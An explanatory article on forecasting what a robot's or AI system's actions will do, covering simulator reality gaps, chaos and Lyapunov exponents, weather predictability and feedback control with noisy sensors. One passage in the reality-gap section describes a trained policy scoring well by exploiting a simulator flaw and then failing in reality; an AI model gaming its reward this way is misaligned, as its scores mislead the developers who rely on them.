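# Predicting the Real-World Consequences of AI Actions under Sensor Noise and Chaotic Dynamics

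## Predicting what an AI system's action will do

Some AI systems act directly on the world by steering vehicles, moving goods in warehouses, or sending commands to other software. Developers usually want to predict the consequences before such a system acts. They often do this by running the action in a simulator, a program that computes how a situation would unfold. The real outcome can differ from the simulated one, and how much it differs depends on the sensors, the simulator, and the system that the action disturbs.

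Suppose a robot arm has to push a cardboard box 30 cm along a shelf, until it stands next to another box. The *state* is the full set of quantities that determine how the arm and box will move, including the box's position, orientation and speed, the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and how weight is distributed inside the box. No robot has access to all of this. A camera above the shelf and angle sensors in the joints supply observations, each slightly off. *Sensor noise* is the random difference between a reading and the true value, as when the box is 12.0 cm from the end of the shelf but the camera gives 12.2 cm at one moment and 11.9 cm at the next. The *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns observations into actions (here, motor commands). A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end, in the simulator or on the real shelf.

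The arm can push in *open loop*, where a computer plans the whole thirty-centimetre movement from one camera image and the arm carries it out whatever the box does. In *closed loop*, a new image arrives every tenth of a second, say, and the policy corrects the movement each time, so the arm shifts its point of contact if the box begins to turn. The same small mistake about the box can therefore ruin an open-loop push but barely affect a closed-loop one.

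*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how robots trained in simulation perform outside it, describes this picture using the notation of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. At time step $t$ the system is in state $s_t$ and the robot takes action $a_t$. The transition dynamics $T$ give the next state $s_{t+1}$, or a probability for each possible next state. The observation model $O$ gives the sensor reading $z_t$ that a state produces. Since the policy has no access to $s_t$, it uses a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over states that the robot updates from its past actions and readings. In this notation, the prediction problem is to calculate how likely the various later states are, given the belief $b_0$ and a proposed action, which can be a fixed sequence of commands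 or a whole policy.

### How a forecast of the push goes wrong

The simulator may start from the wrong state. Suppose the camera measures the box as two millimetres closer to the wall than it is. The simulated arm then pushes the box at its centre, while the real arm pushes it slightly off centre, and the real box turns as it slides. Sensor noise can cause an error in the starting state, and so can anything the sensors don't measure, such as a heavy item that has rolled into one corner of the box.

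The simulator's rules may also be wrong, which is called *model error*. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that most robot simulators assume perfectly rigid bodies and reduce contact to a few points with idealised friction. Real cardboard sags, and its friction with the shelf varies with speed and across the surface. Even with a perfect starting state, such a simulator would probably predict the wrong stopping place for the box.

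Finally, random disturbances can occur during the action. Someone might knock the shelf with a cart, or grit might get under the box halfway along. No measurement at the start would have revealed either. According to the same survey, simulators tend to omit such disturbances or replace them with simple bell-curve noise, whereas real disturbances are correlated in space and time.

The boundaries between these sources depend partly on how the simulator is set up. A friction value is part of the rules if a programmer fixes it in the equations, but part of the state if the robot estimates it afresh for each shelf. The cart would also be part of the state if the simulator covered the whole building.

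The same difficulty arises in experiments. *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017) describes an industrial robot that pushed a steel block one centimetre at a time, a hundred times for each combination of contact point and angle. Any differences in how it made the repeated pushes were too small for its sensors and actuators to resolve. For some pushes the block ended up in nearly the same place every time, for others the end points scattered widely, and for a few they fell into separate clusters. The paper attributes the scatter mainly to the pushing itself, because the tracking system was too precise for sensor noise to explain it. *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (2018) examines sequences of 2,000 repeated pushes from the dataset used to train the earlier model. It reports that the motion depended on the block's initial orientation and that the dataset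 contained a bias. Some of the variation that a model treats as random can therefore follow a rule that the model doesn't include.

Weather forecasting has a similar list of error sources. In the talk *Predictability* (Lorenz, 1972), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose work in the 1960s started modern research on chaos, attributed the forecast errors of his day mainly to incomplete observation of large-scale weather, incomplete knowledge of the physics, and the approximations needed to compute it. The first is an error in the starting state, and the other two are model error. He did not think the fine detail of the atmosphere, where a butterfly's influence would begin, was the main cause.

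### What chaos is, and what it is not

In mathematics, *chaos* is deterministic, bounded motion in which nearby states separate exponentially on average. Deterministic means that each state has exactly one possible future, so a system can be chaotic without any randomness. Bounded means that the motion stays within limits. Exponential separation means that a tiny distance between two states grows by a typical factor in each unit of time, until it is about as large as the limits allow.

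The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008, revised 2024) describes stretching and folding as the mechanism that lets states keep separating without leaving the bounds. The dynamics pull neighbouring states apart and then fold the stretched region back over itself, much as a baker works dough. Stretching alone is not enough for chaos. Under the rule "multiply by 1.1", two neighbouring numbers move apart exponentially, but they also grow forever and never return, and the encyclopedia gives this rule as an example that a good definition of chaos should exclude. No definition has won general agreement. Scientists mostly look for a positive Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a tiny difference between two states grows, but every proposed definition, including that one, has known counterexamples. Applying any of these definitions outside mathematics is also a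 problem, because the exponent concerns infinitely small differences and real measurement errors are never that small.

*Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) distinguishes chaos from randomness, which people often confuse, by how many things can happen next: only one in a chaotic system, but two or more in a random one. A chaotic system restarted from exactly the same state would therefore repeat itself exactly. But nobody can measure or restore a real state exactly, so the behaviour looks random to an observer.

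A system does not have to be complex to be chaotic. Lorenz's best-known chaotic system has three variables, and a pendulum given a regular push can also be chaotic. Conversely, a conveyor line may have thousands of moving parts and still deliver each parcel as scheduled. The number of parts affects how much work a forecast takes, but it does not determine whether small errors grow.

People perhaps most often miss the distinction between chaos and a single threshold. Suppose the arm pushes the box past the end of the shelf. The box falls if its centre of mass stops a millimetre beyond the edge, but stays if it stops a millimetre short. These nearly identical states lead to very different results, but they diverge only at the edge, and afterwards the box lies still in either case. Motter and Campbell compare chaos with an ordinary pendulum, whose possible motions diverge only near the upright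 position, whereas those of a chaotic system diverge at every point. The old verse in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail describes a threshold, like the box. Lorenz thought it illustrated plain instability, according to National Geographic's *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*, and the verse also implies that no later small event reverses the outcome.

This difference matters when deciding whether to let a robot act, because engineers can locate the edge of a shelf and keep the box ten centimetres away from it, but they cannot avoid a sensitivity that recurs along the whole path. A box that slides and stops is not chaotic, because friction brings it to rest. The air around a drone can be chaotic, and Aljalbout and colleagues list atmospheric turbulence among the phenomena that a simulator could not reproduce in detail even with a perfect model.

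A chaotic system can still be predictable, because errors take time to grow, and in some regions of the system they shrink for a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a myth that chaos implies unpredictability, and points out that an evening weather forecast is useful although the atmosphere is chaotic.

### Different questions about the same push

Whether the push is predictable depends on what someone wants to know about it. They may want to predict the exact path, meaning the box's position and angle at each moment, or an event, such as whether the box falls. They may also want to predict an average, such as the share of a thousand pushes that end with the box in place, or the difference the action makes compared with a gentler push or no push.

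The exact path is the most sensitive of these targets because every source of error affects it. An event, such as the box falling, can be easier or harder to predict than the path. If the box is in the middle of the shelf, a forecaster can be wrong about its position by several centimetres and still be sure that it will not fall. But when the box is at the edge, even knowing its position to within a millimetre may not be enough to tell whether it will fall.

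Averages can often be predicted even when exact paths cannot. In the 1972 talk, Lorenz proposed that over the years tiny disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events. He added that a week's average temperature or total rainfall may be predictable further ahead than whole weather patterns are. *Variations on chaos in physics* (2016) objects that this half of his message has had less attention than the butterfly. However, an average can mislead once the conditions behind it change. If the warehouse switches to a shinier cardboard, last year's success rate is a poor forecast even though nothing chaotic has happened.

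*Stow* (2025) reports on a robot that packs items into fabric storage pods in a large e-commerce warehouse. Human observers labelled the results of 100,000 attempts, including whether the robot had damaged anything. The robot succeeded more often when it put an item into free space than when it first had to sweep other items aside, which involves much more contact. A manager could use these success rates to forecast next week's totals without predicting the motion of any single item, but the rates do not show how sweeping affects the chance of success in a given bin. The robot presumably sweeps where free space is short, and those bins may be harder to fill by any method.

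That last question is about the difference an action makes, but nobody ever observes both what happens with the action and what would have happened without it. Lorenz remarked that if we disturb the atmosphere and watch what follows, we never learn what it would have done undisturbed. A simulator can run both versions. This works well for the box, and the comparison may be more trustworthy than either forecast alone, since a simulator with too much friction will make the box stop short after both a hard push and a gentle one but still show correctly which push moves it further. In a chaotic system, a single pair of runs is much less informative. The two will separate whatever the action was, so most of their eventual difference has little to do with the action's merits. The review *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) makes a related point, that the butterfly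 effect means the amplification of small disturbances defeats long-range prediction in practice, although people often take it to mean that a butterfly literally causes a storm.

### Reality gap and performance gap

Two quantities describe how far a simulator is from the world, and they answer different questions. Aljalbout and colleagues define the *reality gap* as the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Its main parts are a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

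$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is some measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the states and actions that occur in reality. We compare the next states that the simulator and reality produce from the same state and action, and then the sensor readings that each produces from the same state.

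The *performance gap* concerns a particular policy $\pi$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected score, a sum of rewards over a rollout in which later rewards count for less. Then

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|.$$

The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. Suppose the simulator gives the shelf half its real friction, and a rollout scores 1 if the box ends within a centimetre of its target and 0 otherwise. In open loop, the error would show immediately. In closed loop, the policy uses camera feedback to correct the box's position until it is in place, so the success rate might be 96 per cent in simulation and 95 per cent on the real shelf. The motions differ throughout, but feedback removes most of the difference by the end, and the score does not measure the rest. This is why Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact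 copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary for a policy to transfer.

The performance gap can also be zero when the simulator mispredicts individual outcomes. Suppose one box in ten is tall, one in ten is heavy, and none is both. If a policy fails on exactly the tall boxes in simulation and exactly the heavy boxes in reality, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time in each. The gap is zero, yet the simulator gives the wrong answer for one box in five. A policy that fails everywhere also has a gap of zero. Aljalbout and colleagues write the aim of transfer as minimising $G_{\text{perf}}$, but this formula needs the unstated condition that the policy succeeds at its task.

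A policy can also fail in reality when the reality gap is small. Training can produce a policy that scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, such as a corner of the shelf where simulated boxes slide without friction. The flaw may add very little to the reality gap, which averages over situations that arise in reality, but the policy may still fail on the real shelf because it relies entirely on boxes sliding freely in that corner.

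Terms vary between authors. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) calls the performance gap the "sim-to-real gap". RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) also defines the gap for a particular policy. It applies the vocabulary to agents built on large pretrained models, with separate gaps in observation, action, transition and reward.

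The performance gap compares final scores, and the dynamics gap compares single steps that start from the same state in simulation and reality, so neither describes how error develops during a rollout. In a forecast, the simulated and real states match at most once, at the start. Every later simulated step starts from the result of the previous one, which is a state the real box was never in. Whether that discrepancy then shrinks or grows depends on the system.

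## How small errors grow into large ones

An error that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. If $\delta$ is the distance between the simulated state and the real one, and $\lambda$ is a constant growth rate, then $d\delta/dt = \lambda\delta$, and a starting error $\delta_0$ becomes

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

The error grows if $\lambda$ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. In most systems the rate changes from moment to moment, so mathematicians use its long-run average. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

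$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta_0}.$$

*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition needs the two limits in this order. The starting error has to shrink to zero first, so that the error stays small throughout the run. In the opposite order, the error in a bounded system would eventually stop growing while $t$ kept increasing, and the formula would give zero. A system has as many exponents as it has variables, one for each independent direction in which an error can point. The largest usually matters most, because almost any error lies partly in the fastest-growing direction, and that part eventually outgrows the rest.

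*Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) gives a general reason to expect small errors to grow in a bounded system that never repeats itself. Once the system has settled down, a path that stays within bounds must return very close to some point it has already passed. If small differences stayed small, the path would then roughly repeat its earlier course. A path that never repeats must therefore be unstable, meaning that some small differences grow.

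### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecast is useful as long as its error stays below some tolerance $\Delta$. The prediction horizon $T$ is the time at which the error reaches that tolerance, so $\Delta = \delta_0 e^{\lambda T}$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

The sensor's error $\delta_0$ appears only inside the logarithm, so improving the sensor extends the horizon slowly. Halving the error adds $0.69/\lambda$ to the horizon, and dividing it by ten adds $2.3/\lambda$, whatever the original error. Doubling the horizon with a better sensor requires squaring the ratio of tolerance to error. If the error is a hundredth of the tolerance, it has to fall to a ten-thousandth, and doubling the horizon again requires a hundred-millionth. Halving the growth rate $\lambda$ doubles the horizon with no change to the sensor.

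In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) uses a pinball example in an argument about the limits of any intelligence, however advanced. Three disks stand in a triangle near the top of the table. Each has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between any two is 5 cm. The ball travels in a straight line and bounces off a disk as light does off a mirror.

Let $b$ be the distance by which the ball's line of travel misses the centre of the disk. The ball then strikes the disk at an angle $\theta$ from the head-on point, where $b = R\sin\theta$. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance $db_0$ to the side. It strikes at a slightly different angle, and the difference $d\theta$ satisfies $db_0 = R\cos\theta\, d\theta$. Because each ball leaves at the same angle as it arrived, a surface turned by $d\theta$ turns the outgoing path by $2\,d\theta$. Both balls travel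 at least the distance $L$ before they reach another disk, and by then they are at least $2L\,d\theta$ apart:

$$db_1 \ \geq\ 2L\,d\theta \ =\ \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \ \geq\ \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0 \ =\ 5\,db_0.$$

The last inequality holds because $\cos\theta$ is never more than 1. After $N$ bounces the error is at least $5^N$ times the original. An error of $10^{-10}$ m, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the middle, the other misses it.

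The exponent is at least $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ per bounce, so the horizon is at most $\ln(\Delta/\delta_0)/\ln 5$ bounces. With a tolerance of 2 cm, a sensor accurate to 0.1 mm gives at most $\ln 200/\ln 5$, or about 3.3 bounces. A sensor accurate to 1 µm, which is a hundred times better, raises that limit to about 6.2. Heninger notes that precision much finer than an atom would not help, because by the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics a more exact position makes the velocity less certain, and the forecast fails after a similar number of bounces.

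The derivation assumes a flat, frictionless table, perfectly circular disks, a ball that loses no energy, and two balls that start with exactly the same velocity. Heninger argues that a real table would be harder to predict. The derivation also treats the paths as parallel again before each bounce, although they are already spreading apart when they reach the second disk. If we include that spread for a ball bouncing head-on between two disks, the error grows by a factor of about 6.9 per bounce, and atomic precision is enough to predict about ten bounces. But the derivation also treats the ball as a point. A ball of real width moves like a point among larger disks with narrower gaps, which makes errors grow more slowly. The figure of 12 therefore depends on how the table is idealised, but the logarithmic relationship would hold under all of these corrections.

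### What the exponent hides

On Heninger's table, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. Growth in most chaotic systems is much less even. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with Lorenz's three-variable system from 1963, whose path loops around two lobes and switches between them irregularly. Palmer starts a small ring of neighbouring states in three places. In one place the ring doesn't grow at all. In another it stretches into a banana shape, making it unclear whether the system will change lobes. Midway between the lobes, it soon spreads so widely that no useful forecast remains. All three cases have the same Lyapunov exponent, because the exponent averages over the whole path. *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell* (Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith, 1995) studied how long errors take to double in the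 same system and concluded that such an average need not be typical.

A *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* describes growth over a particular stretch of time, from a particular start:

$$\gamma_t = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta_0}.$$

If an error grows tenfold in one hour and halves in the next, its finite-time exponent is 2.3 per hour over the first hour, −0.7 over the second, and 0.8 over both. Someone deciding whether to act now needs the exponent for the next hour, starting from the present state, and the long-run average does not provide it.

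A single extreme run can also greatly raise the average error growth. If errors double in nine runs and grow a thousandfold in the tenth, the mean growth factor is about 102, far higher than in most of the runs. Valadão and colleagues instead average the logarithms of the growth factors, which in this example gives a factor of about 3.7. The mean is useful for estimating the total size of the errors, but it is a poor guide to an ordinary run.

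Errors also stop growing once they are as large as the system allows, but the exponential formula does not include this limit. According to the formula, the two pinballs would be more than nine kilometres apart after 20 bounces. The horizon formula is only reliable when the tolerance is well below the size at which errors stop growing.

### Estimating an exponent from paired runs

Researchers usually estimate an exponent by running a simulator twice from almost the same state. They let the two runs separate for a short time, record the factor by which the gap has grown, and then move the second run back towards the first to restore the gap's original size. They keep the gap's direction because it has begun to line up with the fastest-growing direction. After many repetitions, the average logarithm of the growth factors, divided by the time between resets, approximates $\lambda$. Without the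 resets, the gap would eventually stop growing and the estimate would fall towards zero.

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) used an extended version of this method to measure all the exponents of simulated robots under trained neural-network policies. They introduced a separate offset of $10^{-4}$ for each dimension of the state and followed the offsets for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps they reset the offsets' lengths and made them perpendicular again, since otherwise all of them would have turned towards the direction of fastest growth. They averaged the results over 20 starting states. In the walking and running tasks, the largest exponent was positive for every training method they tried and zero when no policy was acting.

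This method requires two runs that start from nearly identical states, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but rarely possible in a real system. The estimated exponent therefore describes the simulator, and the real system's exponent may differ if the simulator's equations are wrong.

### When smaller errors grow faster

The horizon formula uses one growth rate for an error from its tiny initial size up to the tolerance. A turbulent fluid has no single rate, because it contains motions of many sizes and the small ones change faster. According to Palmer, Lorenz noted in his 1972 talk that errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside those clouds double faster still.

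In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that such a fluid may have a finite prediction horizon that no reduction of the starting error can lengthen. Beyond that horizon, two forecasts that started almost the same differ as much as two randomly chosen states. He examined the idea using a simplified two-dimensional flow with roughly the atmosphere's extent and energy, calculating how the average error at each scale affects the errors at other scales. Motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, those the size of the highs and lows on a weather map for a few days, and the largest for a few weeks. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) call this finite horizon the *real butterfly effect* to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. A more descriptive name is the *multi-scale butterfly effect*.

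Valadão and colleagues credit the simplest derivation to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly. An error in eddies of one size takes roughly one turnover time, the time in which such an eddy goes round once, to spoil the eddies twice as large. In the standard theory of turbulence, due to Andrey Kolmogorov, the turnover time of an eddy is proportional to its size to the power $2/3$. Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. If the largest eddies turn over in a time $T_0$, an error that starts $n$ halvings below them spoils them after

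$$T = T_0\left(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots + 0.63^n\right) \ <\ \frac{T_0}{1-0.63} \approx 2.7\,T_0.$$

An error that starts in eddies a quarter the size of the largest takes about $2.0\,T_0$ to reach the largest eddies. If it starts in eddies a thousand times smaller than the largest, it takes $2.69\,T_0$. Starting it at a vanishingly small scale would raise this only to $2.70\,T_0$, because the added steps take almost no time.

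Palmer makes the same point with a weather model that forecasts low-pressure systems seven days ahead. He supposes that halving the spacing of the model's grid adds half of seven days, that halving it again adds a quarter, and so on. Unlimited computing power would then extend the forecast to 14 days. With a ratio of 0.63 instead of one half, the limit would be about 19 days. Any fixed ratio below 1 gives a finite limit.

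Whether the ratio is below 1 depends on how the fluid's energy is spread over the scales. Suppose the energy at wavenumber $k$, which is large for small eddies, is proportional to $k^{-p}$. ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European weather-forecasting centre, gives a turnover time proportional to $k^{(p-3)/2}$ and a sum that is finite only if $p$ is less than 3. Kolmogorov's theory has $p = 5/3$, which gives the power of $2/3$ used above. At $p = 3$, every step up the scales takes the same time, so each halving of the scale at which the error starts adds the same amount to the horizon, as in the logarithmic rule of ordinary chaos.

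Lorenz's 1963 system, which has no hierarchy of fast and slow eddies, has no such limit on prediction. With the usual settings, its largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9, so each tenfold reduction in the starting error extends the forecast by about 2.5 of the model's time units. Although the system is chaotic, a forecaster can, in principle, predict it as far ahead as desired by measuring the starting state accurately enough.

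Valadão and colleagues describe both kinds of behaviour with a *finite-size Lyapunov exponent*, the growth rate of an error that has reached size $\delta$. They measure it by recording how long errors take on average to grow from $\delta$ to a slightly larger size. In a system like Lorenz's 1963 model, this rate stays roughly constant until the error saturates. They also measured it in a shell model, a toy version of turbulence that has one variable for each scale and no spatial layout. Over the range of scales where turbulence passes energy from large eddies to small ones, the rate was proportional to $1/\delta^2$. The horizon is then proportional to $\Delta^2 - \delta_0^2$, where $\Delta$ is the tolerance and $\delta_0$ is the starting error. If the starting error is a tenth of the tolerance, eliminating it lengthens the horizon by about 1 per cent.

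Better measurement could in principle push the horizon past this ceiling, but not in practice. Below a certain size, viscosity smooths a fluid's motion, and errors this small grow at a single exponential rate again. Each tenfold reduction in the starting error would then extend the horizon by the same amount. But for the atmosphere, Valadão and colleagues' estimates put that rate at around 30,000 divided by $T_0$, so extending the horizon by one $T_0$ would mean dividing the starting error by a number with more than 13,000 digits. Long before measurements became that precise, the random thermal motion of molecules would be the larger source of error. When the researchers ran two copies of the shell model from identical states with different thermal noise, the copies still separated, and their difference then grew at the same rates as any other error.

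### What remains disputed about the atmosphere

Nobody has proved that the multi-scale butterfly effect follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. Palmer connects the question to the unsolved problem of whether those equations always have smooth and unique solutions. Palmer, Döring and Seregin cite evidence from idealised atmospheric simulators and operational forecasts. They conclude that the effect exists for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scales that viscosity smooths. They describe the effect as intermittent, so it may not affect a forecast made on a given day.

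Lorenz's 1969 calculation used equations for two-dimensional flow but assumed $p = 5/3$, which belongs to three-dimensional turbulence. Two-dimensional turbulence has $p = 3$, the value at which the ceiling disappears. Lutsko (2019) explains this well-known weakness in *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?*, and Richard Rotunno and Chris Snyder addressed it in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*. Durran and Weyn (2016) report that the real atmosphere's energy follows the $5/3$ law only at wavelengths below about 400 km, and that above this $p$ is 3 and errors spread more slowly. This probably moves the ceiling without removing it, because the sum has to converge at the smallest scales, which still follow Lorenz's assumption, and only four or five doublings of wavelength lie between 400 km and the largest weather patterns.

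*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) presents a stronger objection. Its calculations suggest that interactions among many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable. But the calculations use two-dimensional equations, so the same doubt applies to how well they represent the atmosphere at small scales.

Researchers also disagree on a more practical question, which is which errors spoil today's forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms in which the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in the large-scale pattern, rather than errors that grow from the smallest eddies, may often limit regional forecasts. If so, better observations of the large scales should still improve forecasts, and the ultimate limit on predictability matters mainly for later progress. In *Missing the Butterfly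 and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based weather models show the diminishing returns Lorenz predicted, while AI models generally do not. They still describe the effect's practical relevance as debated.

In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* (2024), Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argue that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction dominates at the butterfly's scale. In a reply with the same title, Palmer (2024) calls their model plausible but heuristic, and says that even the motion of individual molecules may affect large-scale flow in a finite time. Shell-model experiments by Valadão and colleagues partly support both positions. A disturbance below the viscous scale first shrank, often by several orders of magnitude, and then grew exponentially. With thermal noise included, the disturbance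 stopped shrinking once it reached the level of the noise, and from then on its growth looked like that of the noise alone. These results suggest that a flap could eventually change the weather, but that the motion of air molecules would do so even without the flap.

The often-quoted two-week limit is an average. Palmer says that day-to-day weather is sometimes predictable for longer and sometimes for less. Slow, large-scale patterns can be predicted well beyond two weeks. ECMWF's *Living with the butterfly effect* reports that the centre's 2013 forecasting system had skill in predicting the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of tropical rain that travels eastward around the globe, up to about 27 days ahead.

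## Sensor noise and feedback control

The growth formulas above describe uncorrected errors. A robot under closed-loop control keeps correcting its errors using noisy sensor readings, so the noise affects both how the robot moves and how accurately anyone can forecast its motion.

In one cycle of the box-pushing robot, the box is 12.0 cm from the end of the shelf, but the camera measures 12.2 cm. The robot's software averages this reading with a forecast from the previous cycle and estimates 12.1 cm. The policy computes a push for a box at 12.1 cm, so when the arm applies it, the box stops a millimetre from its target. The next cycle starts with this physical displacement. Sensor noise enters closed-loop control with every reading, whereas it enters open-loop control only once, through the image used for planning. But each closed-loop reading also reflects the earlier errors, so the policy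 can remove them.

### What past readings are worth

A robot can reduce the effect of sensor noise by combining many readings, provided the old ones are still relevant. The standard method is the *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Suppose the state is a single number $x$, such as a ball's distance from its intended path, and each step multiplies it by a known factor $a$, so that $x' = ax$. The sensor reports $y = x + v$, where $v$ is a random error with variance (average squared size) $r$. Assume there is no *process noise*, meaning random disturbance to $x$ itself.

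Let $P$ be the variance of the error in the filter's estimate just after a reading. By the next step the error has grown by a factor of $a$, so its variance is $a^2P$. The filter then averages this forecast with the new reading, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. With the best weights, the inverses of the two variances add:

$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{a^2P} + \frac{1}{r}.$$

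After enough steps $P$ stops changing. Setting $P_{\text{new}} = P$ gives, for $a$ greater than 1,

$$P = r\left(1 - \frac{1}{a^2}\right).$$

For $a = 5$, the growth factor in Heninger's pinball derivation, $P$ is $0.96r$, so using all the earlier readings reduces the variance by only 4 per cent compared with using the latest reading alone. For $a = 1.1$, $P$ is $0.17r$, a reduction of 83 per cent. Earlier readings help less when $a$ is larger because their errors grow by a factor of $a$ at each step. A reading from one step ago is worth $1/a^2$ of a fresh one, a reading from two steps ago $1/a^4$, and so on. The whole history, including the latest reading, is worth 1.04 fresh readings with $a = 5$ and about 5.8 with $a = 1.1$. If $a$ is exactly 1, old readings are worth as much as fresh ones, and the variance after $n$ readings is $r/n$.

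Real filters do worse than this. Process noise adds to the forecast's variance at every step, and nobody knows $a$ exactly. A filter can also underestimate its own error. If $a$ is 1, the calculated variance shrinks towards zero, so the filter gives new readings almost no weight and misses any slow drift that its equation leaves out. Engineers often guard against this by enlarging the calculated variance, which is called *inflation*.

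### What feedback makes predictable

Take $a = 5$ again, with a starting error of 0.1 mm. If nothing corrects it, the error is 0.5 mm after one step, then 2.5 mm, 12.5 mm and, after four steps, 62.5 mm. Now let the robot add a correction $u$ at each step, so that $x' = 5x + u$, and let it choose $u = -5y$. Since $y = x + v$,

$$x' = 5x - 5(x + v) = -5v.$$

The old deviation has dropped out, leaving only the latest sensor error, multiplied by five. If the sensor error never exceeds 0.1 mm, $x$ stays within 0.5 mm of its target, however many steps the task takes.

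Replacing the raw reading with the Kalman estimate helps as much as expected from the previous calculation. The typical deviation falls from 5 to 4.9 times the typical sensor error when $a = 5$, and from 1.1 to 0.46 times when $a = 1.1$.

With feedback, therefore, a forecaster can predict before the task starts where $x$ will be at step 1,000, to within half a millimetre, but can't predict what correction the robot will make at that step. Each correction equals 25 times the previous sensor error minus 5 times the current one, so it can be up to 3 mm in either direction, and it depends on sensor errors that haven't happened yet.

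The corrections may have side effects that the loop does not contain. For example, a two-wheeled robot can stay upright by driving its wheels back and forth under its weight, with its lean as the controlled quantity $x$. Suppose every correction also rolls the robot along the floor by the same distance, and the sensor errs by 0.1 mm each time in a random direction. The displacements add up to roughly $2\sqrt{n}$ mm after $n$ steps, which is 2 cm after 100 steps and 20 cm after 10,000, while the lean stays within half a millimetre. To keep the robot in place on the floor as well, its designer would have to measure its position and correct that too. Other side effects, such as the charge the robot uses or its getting in people's way, would also have to be measured and corrected.

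The guarantee also depends on three things that the equation leaves out.

- Delay. If each reading arrives one step late, the error has grown by another factor of five before the correction acts, so the bound rises from 0.5 mm to 2.5 mm. With two steps of delay it is 12.5 mm. Control thus requires a forecast that reaches as far as the delay, and the prediction horizon of the uncorrected system has to be longer than that, but it can be far shorter than the task.
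- A wrong growth factor. If the true factor is 5.5 and the robot still corrects by $-5y$, half of each deviation survives to the next step and the bound doubles to 1 mm. If the true factor is above 6, the deviation grows in spite of the corrections.
- Limited force. Suppose the largest possible correction is 3 mm. A knock that moves $x$ by 1 mm then leads to deviations of 2, 7 and 32 mm, and the robot never recovers. After any knock larger than 0.75 mm, the growth outruns the correction.

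The last of these is a threshold, like the edge of the shelf. With feedback, the system is sensitive to small differences near this threshold rather than at every step, and an engineer can try to keep it well inside the threshold.

### How much information the loop needs

A sensor's readings have to reach the controller, and the connection may carry only so much. The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum. In a linear system with several variables, the *eigenvalues* $\lambda_i$ are the factors by which errors in its independent directions grow or shrink at each step. No controller can stabilise the system unless it receives more bits per step than

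$$\sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|.$$

Only the directions in which errors grow matter, since errors in the other directions die out on their own. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with a general version of the theorem, and Nair and Evans with a version for noisy systems.

For $a = 5$ the minimum is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits per step. Suppose the controller can locate $x$ only to within a 1 mm interval. One step later the interval is 5 mm wide. A two-bit message can distinguish four sections of it, so the controller can narrow the interval only to 1.25 mm, and the uncertainty keeps growing. A three-bit message distinguishes eight sections, each about 0.6 mm wide, so the uncertainty shrinks. An average rate between 2.32 and three bits per step also works if the sensor sends one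 longer message every few steps. Over three steps, for example, the interval grows 125-fold, and a seven-bit message distinguishes 128 sections, which is just enough. With $a = 1.1$, one bit every seven steps is enough.

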